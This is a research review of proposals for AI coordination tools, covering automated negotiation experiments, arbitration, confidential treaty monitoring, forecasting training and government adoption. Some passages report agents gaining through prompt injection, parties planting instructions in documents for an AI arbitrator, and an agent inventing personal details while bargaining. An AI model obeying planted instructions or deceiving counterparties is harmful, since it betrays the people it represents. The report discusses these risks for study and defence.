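Forethought accepts that lying will sometimes be worthwhile, but wants a mediator under which it rarely is, gains little, or works only in situations that are hard to recognise. Recent mathematics gives this some support. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that, among rules that give traders no reason to lie, the best always secure at least half of the possible gains between one buyer and one seller, and that no higher guarantee is possible. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee to a broad class of more complicated markets. Markets with many traders can do better under the rules described in *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), which give up at most the least valuable of the worthwhile trades. With ten such trades, they keep at least 90%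 of the gains.

The guarantee of one half assumes that everyone knows how likely each possible value is and expects the other side to be honest. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) proves that no rules can guarantee any fixed share of the gains if honesty has to be the best choice whatever the other side does. A one-off treaty between rival governments may be closer to this case, since neither has good statistics on what the other would accept.

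Favourable cases are still easy to handle. If both sides can only accept or reject a fixed price, neither has a reason to lie about what the deal is worth to them. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price can capture at least half of the gains from trade if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

All these results assume that nobody can check what the parties claim. An AI mediator could check some of those claims if it were able to inspect a company's accounts or a government's records, so better monitoring would also make negotiation easier.

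### What happened when AI agents bargained

Among recent experiments, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the most realistic because people exchanged their own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent then traded for each person with a $100 budget, without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People generally rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

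Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, though people exchanged goods in only one. In two versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

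People did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent, so customer satisfaction is a poor test of a negotiating tool. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

One agent bought its client a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and another invented details about moving into a new home. The traders were colleagues in a friendly market, so the experiment shows little about how agents would cope with opponents trying to exploit them.

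*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) also found that stronger models got better deals in simulated sales of cars, electronics and property. The nine models tested are now old. When a weaker model sold to DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, the price was on average 9.5% lower than when DeepSeek-R1 was both buyer and seller. Weaker buyers paid up to 2% more. The weaker models also made mistakes that no client would accept. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases. Some buyers revealed a generous budget and then agreed to pay more than the list price, and others kept haggling until time ran out.

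When AI agents negotiate over money, the result may depend more on which agent holds the money than on which agent asks for it. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 games in which one agent had $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible, while another tried to persuade it to give some away. The identity of the agent with the money explained 47% of the variation in how much it gave, while that of the agent asking explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

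Training changed these results. After Sadab and colleagues trained a small model on conversations in which the assistant persuades people, the model gave away 84% of its money, up from 12%. Nothing in the training data was malicious, and a standard test for harmful requests would not have caught the change. Training another small model to imitate two agents that never lost reduced its losses from 95% to 1%. But those agents succeeded mainly by refusing, and always refusing would prevent a treaty negotiator from reaching any agreement.

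The case for AI negotiators depends on their finding deals that benefit both sides, and the evidence that they can do this is weaker. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it but did not reliably use it to get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. Requiring an agent to say what it wanted in return for each concession did not make the final deals more efficient. A mediator could avoid some of this weakness by using the language model only to learn what people want and leaving the search for a deal to ordinary optimisation software.

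It is less clear how much an agent's instructions matter. In a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, 253 people wrote instructions for agents that then held about 120,000 negotiations. Agents told to be warm reached more deals but got less from each one. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to be aggressive had no significant effect on sales or prices. Every agent in the competition used the same small model, so only the instructions could make a difference, while Anthropic's participants gave brief preferences in an interview. Agents in the competition could also gain through prompt injection, which means slipping hidden or misleading commands into their messages.

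None of these experiments compared the agents with people bargaining over the same things, so they do not show that AI negotiates better than people. They also did not include the neutral mediator that Forethought's design depends on. The closest test of a mediator used the Habermas Machine, which helped groups agree on statements but did not bargain for anyone.

### Settling disputes

Many deals never happen because enforcing them would cost too much. If a supplier breaks a promise worth $2,000 and arbitration costs $5,000, the customer has no good way to enforce it. If arbitration cost $20, the customer could enforce the promise, and the two sides might make deals they would otherwise avoid.

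In Forethought's design, an AI arbitrator reads the contract before any dispute arises, points out unclear terms and asks both sides to confirm its interpretation. If they later disagree, it collects documents and messages, interviews both sides and simulates a debate between reasonable views of the case. It then explains its decision, and money held in escrow can go to the winner automatically. The loser can pay a small fee for another automated review or a larger one to involve human auditors, with the courts as a last resort.

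Current models can do basic versions of the reading and reasoning these tools require. Sadab and colleagues tested a small part of the job, recording promises, which is much easier than deciding whether somebody broke one. They had a model read the replies in their games and record how much money the speaker had committed. On 60 randomly chosen replies, its figures differed from those of two human readers by an average of $0.22, while the human readers differed from each other by $0.10.

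Forethought considers conflicting evidence about real events an unsolved problem. If a builder and a homeowner submit different photographs of the same wall, an AI arbitrator may have no way to tell which is genuine. Either side might also hide instructions to the AI in its documents. Disputes entirely online are a better place to start, because the platform already has the records. Developers can also run the AI on the same cases as human arbitrators without letting it decide anything. This would show how often they disagree, though not always who was right.

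Both sides also have to believe, before a dispute begins, that the arbitrator is neutral, and courts have to respect its decisions. That may work for commercial contracts, but two governments arguing over an AI treaty have no higher court to enforce the result. For them, an arbitrator's main use would be to give a credible account of what happened.

### Checking secrets without revealing them

The treaty monitor is an example of confidential monitoring. The two governments agree on a question, such as whether either has trained a model above a certain size. An AI auditor then examines the records and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It reports its answer, whether it had enough access, and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Unlike a human inspector, who would remember the records, the system deletes them afterwards.

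Both governments have to trust every step.

| Step | What has to be true | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| One side hands over its records | The records are complete and genuine | Human auditing methods, such as comparing separate sets of records |
| A computer runs the auditor | It runs the agreed software and leaks nothing | Chips that can isolate a program and attest to what is running, though researchers have found ways to attack several designs |
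| The model studies the records | It is competent, neutral and able to resist planted instructions | Models that can search huge sets of documents, but no way to prove that they are neutral |
| The system reports and deletes | The answer reveals only what the two sides agreed, and no copies remain | Ordinary deletion, which an outsider cannot check without trusting the computer |

Incomplete data may be the hardest problem, because better software can't find a data centre that appears in none of the records. AI also makes it easy to produce false documents that agree with one another. Forethought suggests that an auditor might eventually send robots to visit sites and interview staff. Deceiving the auditor would then be much harder, because it would require fake buildings and people as well as paperwork.

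The answers can also reveal too much. A rival could use ten yes-or-no questions about a training run to narrow its size down to one of 1,024 ranges. The two sides therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as their content.

A treaty monitor must also raise very few false alarms, because violations are rare. Suppose it checks 1,000 training runs a year and one breaks the rules. If it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of legal runs, it will make about ten false accusations a year, and only about one accusation in twelve will be correct. For most accusations to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than about one in 1,100 legal runs. A second, more thorough check could achieve this but would need even more access to secret data.

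A related idea is "structured transparency", which means sharing enough information to answer an important question without exposing everything else. 80,000 Hours gives the example of detecting whether somebody is building dangerous weapons without the loss of privacy that ordinary surveillance involves. Forethought proposes a version for democratic oversight, in which software would compare what a public body says with its internal records and report any contradictions. In Britain, the Post Office wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people because of its faulty Horizon computer system, and Forethought thinks better oversight could have prevented this.

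The simplest version would help inspectors search records they already have the right to see. Developers can test it on now-public documents from old cases, such as the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron. Continuous access to an institution's data would probably require new laws, and the institution might resist them or alter what it hands over. Software that mistakes ordinary errors for deception could also ruin an honest department's reputation.

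### Which tools are closest to ready

Forethought lists its six coordination tools roughly in order of how achievable they are with present technology: fast facilitation, automated negotiation, arbitration, background networking, structured transparency, and confidential monitoring.

The first two places still look right. In at least one controlled experiment on decisions, groups with AI facilitators did better than groups without them. Negotiation agents have handled real purchases, and businesses were using earlier negotiation software in 2022. There is less evidence that these negotiation tools do better than people would have done themselves.

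Arbitration seems too high in third place and would be better placed fifth, behind background networking and structured transparency. Forethought itself describes difficult open problems with judgement, evidence and neutrality in arbitration, but thinks current systems could already support networking and the basic work of structured transparency. Agents in Anthropic's market also did a small version of networking when they found suitable trades among more than 500 listings without their clients searching. Networking's main difficulty is privacy, because a database of what people secretly want would be valuable to employers, advertisers and governments.

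Confidential monitoring is the least ready of the six tools, and an AI treaty would need it most. Readiness depends as much on the stakes as on the type of tool. An agent that can sell a bicycle is not ready to negotiate a treaty, because a hostile government would put far more effort into deceiving it. High-stakes versions of all six tools need security and proof of neutrality that do not yet exist. The confidentiality that protects a treaty could also hide price-fixing or a coup plot.

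Less demanding uses could come first. Forethought suggests checking whether a company has wrongly withheld documents in a lawsuit, whether its finances are sound enough for an investor, or whether its suppliers meet ethical standards. These audits have willing customers and would let developers learn how people try to cheat the system. The hardware takes time to design and test, so work on it would have to begin well before a model is reliable enough to act as the auditor.

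## Ways to speed up a chosen tool

A developer who wants a tool sooner can collect better data for it, build software around an existing model, train the model further, or get more computing power. Forethought recommends all of these, but they differ in cost and in how long the benefit lasts.

### Data and benchmarks

Models learn a task best from many examples with known answers, but few collections of such examples exist for good decision-making. Forethought suggests collecting records of mistakes in past decisions, which could help train a tool that warns people about similar mistakes. Researchers who want AI to take over some of their work could save their notes and conversations as well as their finished papers.

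A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Developers can use it to compare versions of a tool automatically, and they tend to work towards whatever it measures. It stays useful until models get nearly everything right or the answers end up in their training data.

Forecasting has an advantage here because the news supplies new answers every day. Finnveden's 2024 article for Forethought describes a possible training loop in which some AIs write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others forecast the answers, and others read the newspaper the next day and score the forecasts. The results then train the next version. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built most of this loop from old news in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, so they did not have to wait for events.

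They started with about 248,000 articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. The model DeepSeek-V3 wrote up to three questions from each article, along with background, a date and the answer. In a later batch, for example, the method turned a Guardian report into a question about who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The answer was Yulia Svyrydenko.

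A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, rejected questions that the article did not clearly answer and picked the best of the rest. Over 40% of the questions it picked contained their own answers, so it rewrote them to remove the answers. A simple text search caught the ones it missed.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| First drafts | 744,963 |
| Valid questions | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
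| Questions that do not give away the answer | 150,500 |
| Questions without numerical answers | 62,279 |
| Questions with answers from 2024 onwards | 52,183 |

The model in training, Qwen3-8B, saw each question with up to five passages of news from at least a month before the answer. It gave its best guess and a probability *q* that the guess was right. Another small model checked the guess against the recorded answer, and the software calculated a reward:

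- for a right answer, 1 + [1 − (1 − *q*)²];
- for a wrong answer, −*q*².

The model attempts each question several times. Suppose it names the right person in two attempts, giving probabilities of 60% and 30%, and the wrong person in two others, giving 50% and 20%. The rewards are 1.84, 1.51, −0.25 and −0.04, for an average of about 0.77. Training makes the reasoning in the above-average attempts more likely and the reasoning in the others less likely.

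The extra 1 for a right answer encourages the model to guess on hard questions. Without it, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores only 0.0025 on average, even if the model reports the 5% correctly. With it, the same guess scores 0.0525. A version trained without the extra 1 answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, compared with about 4% for a version trained with it.

Chandak and colleagues tested their small model on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025. It got a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, though several larger models named the right answer more often. It also got better at yes-or-no questions from Metaculus but still did worse than a few larger models. All the models in the main test had the same five news passages, so the test does not show how the small model would compare with a leading model that could search freely.

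The quality of the questions mattered as much as the quantity. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions helped more than training on 30,000 filtered only for giveaways.

A set of questions like this goes out of date quickly, because questions about 2024 test a model's memory once its training data cover that year. The method lasts longer, since anyone can rerun it on later news. *AlphaBet* (2026) did so to create 52,183 new questions about events between August 2025 and February 2026.

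### Scaffolding and further training

Scaffolding takes a few days or weeks of programming and leaves the model unchanged. In forecasting, it may put the best bots six months to a year ahead of simple ones. News search is one of the most useful parts. It raised accuracy by 9 to 18% in Chandak and colleagues' tests, though retrieving more than five passages brought no further benefit. A scaffold can carry over to the next model, but a stronger model may not need all of its steps. Finnveden expects future AI forecasters to use base rates when helpful, without software that forces them to do so every time.

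Further training can build some of these skills into the model. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model to find its own evidence for more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model decided what to search for and which pages to read, and its reward depended on its final forecast, so it could learn which kinds of research improved its forecasts. On 265 test questions, it effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 against 0.256 on a version of the Brier score) and cost about 5% as much to run.

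Earlier work had removed the need for human examples. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model made several forecasts for each question. The researchers ranked pairs of these forecasts by how close they came to the outcome, then trained the model on the ranked pairs. But ranking by closeness can encourage overconfidence. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, a forecast of 5% will rank above a forecast of 10% nine times out of ten. The Brier score avoids this because a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probability.

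*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones. Combining seven runs of the best model gave a Brier score of 0.190, significantly better than those of much larger models of the time. In simulated bets on Polymarket, it made a profit of $52, a 10% return.

Developers have to repeat the training when a better base model comes out, but they can reuse the software and any questions that are still new to that model. Afifi and colleagues released their software for this purpose.

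### Testing methods on the past

Questions that resolve within a few weeks cannot show which methods work for forecasts several years ahead. Finnveden would like someone to train a competent model without data from the last 3 years, or perhaps the last 30 or 300. Researchers could then ask the model about those years and score its answers immediately, which he calls "past-casting". Forethought would also use such models to compare scenario planning methods.

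Ordinary models contain too much information about the past, and asking them what they know does not help. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5 denied knowing an outcome and then produced the correct value. The cut-off dates that models give are also unreliable. When Chandak and colleagues asked Qwen3 models for their cut-off dates, the answers varied, and the most common were October 2023 and June 2024. The prompts in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) tell the model to give the date when each fact it uses first became public. This could expose some leaks, but later information may still influence which facts the model picks.

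A cleaner solution is to train a model from scratch on text from before a certain date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Tests of how well each model predicts text showed a clear change at its cut-off date, which suggests that its knowledge ends there. The chat models in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) consistently failed to name future presidents, which is the desired result.

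Later information can still get in by several routes:

- Publishers update old articles without changing the date.
- Search engines rank pages partly by what people later found important, so even the order of the results can be a clue.
- Newspapers report some events late, so a question may look like a forecast when its answer is already public.
- Online collections of old documents may include later text, a problem that *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) discusses.
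- If there is too little old text and a modern model writes more, its knowledge of the present may slip in.

The opposite mistake, dating an old page as new, does less harm because it only leaves the model with slightly less to learn from.

It is unclear how much leaks distort results. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) describes evidence from finance, where some researchers found that later training data improved apparent performance and others found no consistent benefit. The chat models without leaks had at least 54% of the comparison models' apparent ability to predict share returns from news. Hindsight may explain much of the gap, but the comparison models were also up to twice as large and had far more training data.

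Dated models are also small. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) identifies two obstacles: the computing power they need and the shortage of old text. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and a method that helps a model of that size may not help a leading one. An AI company could instead train a large model on text in date order and save copies along the way. It would have to decide this before an expensive training run, so Finnveden wants small trials first to check that the order does not make the model worse. A good dated model could stay useful for a long time, since a model trained only on text up to 1913 will always lack information about 1914.

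### Understanding, building and ground truth

Finnveden wants "understanding" abilities, which include forecasting, to advance faster than "building" abilities, which include coding and biotechnology. This may be possible because the two differ in four ways: building has better feedback, is better suited to precise mathematics, divides more easily into specialised parts and is less political. A programmer can test code in seconds, while a diplomat may never find out whether a different offer would have worked. Nobody can calculate whether an alliance will hold the way an engineer calculates the load on a bridge. A forecast about an AI treaty is hard to divide among specialists because it may depend on chips, elections and the history of arms control together.

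Methods that work without clear feedback should therefore help understanding more than building. One is scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help check the work of a stronger AI.

The separation is only partial. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model to forecast, its confidence also became more accurate on tests of science and general knowledge. This improvement probably does little to speed up dangerous technology, but it shows that training for one use can change a model's behaviour in others.

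Short-term forecasting is an exception because its feedback is very clear. Finnveden expects models to learn it by practicing on huge numbers of questions. For forecasts 1 to 12 months ahead there will be less data, but researchers can still find out which kinds of reasoning work best and teach those to the models. Beyond a year, he expects no ground truth to train on, so developers will have to rely on human feedback. They could use the 1-to-12-month questions to learn what feedback to give. They could also have one team make the AI as subtly misleading as possible on those questions and see whether the people it advises notice.

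Forethought thinks most tools can become useful without much ground truth, because general models already make sensible judgements. Making a tool excellent is harder, because without ground truth developers can't tell whether a change improved it.

### Judging research proposals

Tests of research judgement show how well models do when nobody can score the answers objectively. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

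The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident in their choice and scored the two at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on other work but were near chance here. The lowest score was about 41%.

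Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test cannot rank the models. Still, a striking number of strong models did badly, and some of their mistakes were basic. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

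Human judgement is a weak substitute for ground truth here, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right. Before the discussions, other researchers agreed with a given preference only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers had spent 90 minutes on 15 proposals by then, or six minutes each. A commenter on *TASTE* objects that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

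Two other benchmarks show similar weaknesses. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models research published up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with papers from 2026. The models found many of the same topics and methods but rarely the specific approaches that people went on to use. In blind ratings by experts, the AI proposals were furthest behind the human papers on expected success. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, recognised only 5.4% of unsound proposals. A harsher prompt raised this to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

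Letting AI take over research is safer where a benchmark measures success, because people who have to judge the results themselves may not notice the AI's mistakes. When Anthropic studied automated safety research, it chose problems such as deception partly because public benchmarks for them already exist. A tool that advises a government on AI strategy has no such benchmark.

### When AI does the development

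Influencing who gets computing power currently matters less than the other methods, because a useful forecaster can be trained from a small model, as Chandak and colleagues did. Forethought expects this to change as AI takes over product design, programming and experiments. Anyone willing to pay for enough computing power could then build a strong tool quickly, using that power to run AI researchers and their experiments, and perhaps to train specialised models. Supporters of a tool would have to persuade an AI company, a government or a rich funder to commit computing power to it, and the benefit would last only as long as that commitment.

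More computing power does not reliably improve judgement. Baig and colleagues let five models reason for longer on the TASTE test. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60%, but it was the only model that improved under both scoring methods.

Trust and ground truth would therefore become scarce, along with computing power. A forecaster needs at least a year to build a record on one-year forecasts, however quickly AI writes the software. Human judgements can stand in for ground truth, but they become relatively more expensive as everything else gets cheaper. AI judges could be used instead, but someone would have to check them, because their small errors could grow as each system trains the next.

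The shortage will affect some tools more than others. Forethought expects automated development to improve forecasting without severe problems, because forecasts can be scored against outcomes. For tools that track misinformation, Forethought worries most that people will trust the wrong one. Conceptual research, such as work on whether digital minds are conscious, is the hardest case. People are bad at telling whether an idea is clarifying or merely satisfying, so training a tool on their approval could make it persuasive but wrong.

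### What to work on now

If AI will soon do the programming, people should start with the parts AI can't speed up. Suppose a tool for advising officials needs 12 months of records of real decisions, followed by 6 months of programming. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the total only drops from 18 months to 12.6. If somebody has already collected the records by then, the tool takes less than three weeks.

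Forethought suggests collecting expert judgements about what wise decisions look like, and recording researchers' internal discussions from now on. It also suggests designing ways for AI to generate its own training data, in case models can benefit from a good method before they can invent it.

Finnveden has two tests for whether such work will last. The first, based on the bitter lesson, is whether a project uses computation rather than human knowledge, so that it improves as computing power gets cheaper. Automatic question generation passes this test, unlike a list of rules from expert forecasters. The second is whether industry will build something better. Finnveden would leave general-purpose agents and basic methods for training on synthetic data to companies, which have huge incentives to develop them.

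Question generation is less neglected now than it was in 2024. Several teams have built training sets for forecasting, and xAI and Google DeepMind have entered systems in ForecastBench. Large models trained only on text from before a chosen date still look neglected, because most existing ones are small and come from academic finance or history. Such a model would also lack the recent knowledge that a company's customers want.

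Experiments on which arguments lead people towards the truth are another good candidate, and Finnveden considers them more urgent than similar work on AI alone. Researchers can train a model without any information from the past ten years and then test it on questions about that period. They can't find people who know nothing about those years, so they have to ask people questions that nobody can answer yet and wait for the answers.

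## Getting the tools used by governments and AI companies

A finished tool protects nobody until decision-makers rely on it, and adoption can take longer than writing the software. Adoption has six stages, though organisations do not always go through them in this order.

| Stage | What has to happen | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Decision-makers or their staff learn that the tool exists and works | They never see its results |
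| Permission | The organisation approves the tool and buys it | Layers of approval and slow purchasing |
| Security clearance | Specialists agree that it can handle secret data | Too few computers cleared for classified work |
| Fit with existing work | It answers questions that staff already face | It answers questions that nobody asked |
| Trust | Users learn when to believe it | A short track record |
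| Action | Somebody changes a decision because of it | The advice is unwelcome or comes too late |

Overlapping the stages saves time. Suppose clearance takes 9 months and users need to see 12 months of results before they trust a tool. Done one after the other, the two stages take 21 months. If users can try the tool on public information while they wait for clearance, both stages take 12 months in total.

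80,000 Hours illustrates the delay with COVID-19 vaccines, saying that the mRNA technology was proven in the mid-2000s but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. British and American regulators did authorise the first ones that December, but the mid-2000s is too early if "proven" means ready for use. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that chemically modified RNA does not set off the usual inflammatory reaction in cells. Researchers still had to find a safe way to deliver it into the body and test it in people, so much of the 15 years went on development, not on slow adoption. The example is better evidence for preparing early, because companies got from the virus's genetic sequence to an authorised vaccine in under eleven months thanks to the work already done.

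### Accurate forecasts that few officials used

Human forecasting is a closer precedent. From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market in which staff traded points on world events, and the prices showed how likely they thought each event was. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts. Yet one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). The agencies also paid for the forecasting contest that Tetlock's team won, but none of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use forecasts of that kind in a finished report.

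The market never had a permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council took it over from IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, but later returned it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their research mandate, and funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues sorted the interviewees' explanations into five types, and most people gave more than one. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities came up in 56%, and ignorance of the forecasts' accuracy came up in 48%. One interviewee thought middle managers feared a record of their mistakes, and another had assumed that the forecasters were bored colleagues without a real job. Only 8% said the platforms were hard to use, and 8% said their methods were hard to follow, so a better interface would probably have changed little.

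These are opinions from people the researchers mostly knew through forecasting projects or academic work. Also, the main question was how to get new projects past the research stage, not why the old ones had failed.

*Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, by a former member of Tetlock's project, calls such explanations self-serving. For example, a leader may want to know how worried to be about North Korea, but a contest needs a question that can be scored fairly, such as whether a missile will fly more than 900 miles before a certain date. The answer may not help the leader much. These projects also tend to cost at least six figures, and few employees enjoy forecasting. The author runs a competing service that offers briefings from good forecasters, but others make the same criticism about usefulness. The Federation of American Scientists'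 *Collaborative Intelligence* notes that the agencies' contests favoured questions that were easy to score over ones that mattered for policy. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees likewise thought the tools made analysis more accurate without making it more useful.

Officials also had some reason to doubt the prediction market's accuracy. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found that the market clearly beat traditional intelligence reports. But intelligence reports often use phrases such as "it is likely" instead of numbers, so five outside analysts had to convert the wording into probabilities, after making their own forecasts on the same questions. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, argued that the evidence did not yet show which was more accurate.

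Tools that are popular with staff can also be shut down. About 20% of Google's employees placed bets in its internal market over three years, according to the magazine Asterisk (2025), but the project had trouble launching publicly and shut down in 2011.

Britain has done better at getting people to take part. Its government started a forecasting contest called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020, and within about a year 1,300 people from 41 departments had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*. Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, called it a success. But the results are secret (Arc Digital, *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*), so outsiders cannot tell whether the forecasts changed any decisions.

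### Will AI forecasts spread more easily?

In a 2024 article for Forethought, Finnveden guesses that forecasting methods are useful, but not enough for newcomers who use them to outcompete experienced professionals who don't. The professionals therefore face little pressure to change, and working cultures change slowly. He expects AI forecasting to be adopted more easily for two reasons. AI developers already measure performance in numbers, so scoring an AI's probabilities needs no change of culture. AI should also eventually be so much better than human experts that organisations will have strong incentives to switch.

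The first reason has so far proved right for developers, who now compete on public forecasting benchmarks. But it was the culture among the officials who received the forecasts that blocked human forecasting, and scoring AI systems does not change that culture. The second reason is still a prediction, because the best bots have only matched top human forecasters.

Alexander also lists some practical advantages of AI forecasters. Few institutions consult human superforecasters, who are much slower and more expensive. An AI forecaster is a standard product that can earn a reputation under its own name, and people raised on science fiction expect a machine to give precise probabilities such as 11%. AI also removes the need to recruit and entertain hundreds of participants. But these advantages don't put anyone inside the organisation in charge of the tool or make a minister want a probability.

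The record for 2025 and 2026 fits the idea that AI forecasting spreads fastest where nobody needs permission to use it. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch says it is beating the stock market by 25%. These are the founders' own figures, but traders can profit from a good forecaster and can start using one the same day.

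Outside forecasting, one AI system already writes about half of the Community Notes that X shows. AI developers make these tools and could also use them. xAI and Google DeepMind have entered systems in ForecastBench, but that does not mean their executives consult those systems before releasing a model.

Governments are using more AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that US federal use had accelerated but was concentrated in a few large agencies. The use of AI for forecasting seems to be further behind. *LLMs to Fill the Void* describes gains for US intelligence in collecting public information but reports that improvements in forecasting "remain largely unrealized".

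Companies are offering the tools. The American firm Redpoint Advisors launched one called Rift in late October 2026 to estimate the risk of conflict and protest in a country, according to Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026). The launch shows that the firm expects customers, but it doesn't show that officials rely on the product. Intelligence agencies would keep much of their use secret, so the lack of public examples doesn't prove that use is rare. But without such examples, Finnveden's prediction is well supported only in finance.

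### Who gains from adopting a tool

Even if a tool would help an organisation, there may be no one inside willing to introduce it. Forethought argues that adoption has to benefit a particular person or group there, because they will be risking their reputation and spending the organisation's resources. A trader keeps part of the profit from a better forecast, but an intelligence analyst who introduces a forecasting tool may get much of the blame for its mistakes and little credit for its successes.

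Senior experts have even less to gain. At a conference covered in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Tetlock said that high-status forecasters who give explicit numbers can at best tie, and risk losing status if they are wrong. Arc Digital reports that he suggested the American contests lapsed because they had shown how inaccurate experienced professionals were. An AI that outperforms those professionals would threaten them at least as much as the contests did.

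Businesses will probably adopt coordination tools before diplomats do. A company that uses software to renegotiate its supplier contracts keeps the savings, and it can begin with one small contract. Software that monitors a treaty benefits everyone, including countries that paid nothing towards it, while the officials who approve it take the blame for any leak. If the treaty is between two countries, both governments must also accept the software. If each has an even chance of doing so within a year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that both do is 25%. Tools for consulting a whole society also lack a single customer who profits from them, and they can need a lot of computing power.

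Vaintrob (2025) warns in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US government is falling behind the private sector in adopting AI and could become unable to respond to dangers from it. A tool might then help AI companies move faster well before it helps the people meant to oversee them.

### Shortening the delay

Low-stakes use lets people find a tool's faults before much depends on it. X's trial notes for AI writers serve this purpose. Finnveden tentatively favors developing forecasting services outside government first, because he expects more friction inside. But success on easy cases may not carry over to harder ones, such as an AI treaty.

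**Published track records** help with awareness and trust. Metaculus, for example, published results even for the seasons in which bots clearly lost to professionals (*AI forecasting in 2026* lists them). But officials may find stories more persuasive than accuracy. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought a few stories of forecasts that had changed a senior official's decision would do more than any rigorous study. Such stories could win attention, but suppliers can pick the flattering ones.

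**Internal champions** had the most support in those interviews. Many interviewees said a forecasting programme needs a senior backer, preferably one who controls money. One suggested putting some forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, because other offices would then want their work to have the same influence. Of those asked, 60% said analysts should have to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, but some opponents expected this to become a box-ticking exercise. No one has tested these ideas by giving some offices a champion and others none.

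**Privacy and security work** matters most for tools that handle secrets. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from an advocacy group, blames slow purchasing and shortages of classified computing for delaying or ending government AI projects. A forecasting tool that uses only public information could avoid part of this problem. Of the 18 interviewees who told Samotin and colleagues where future platforms should run, half wanted only unclassified platforms and another third wanted both classified and unclassified ones. But even when a tool uses only public information, the questions put to it can reveal secrets. For example, an official who asks a company's server how Iran would respond to a strike next Tuesday reveals that a strike may be under consideration for that day.

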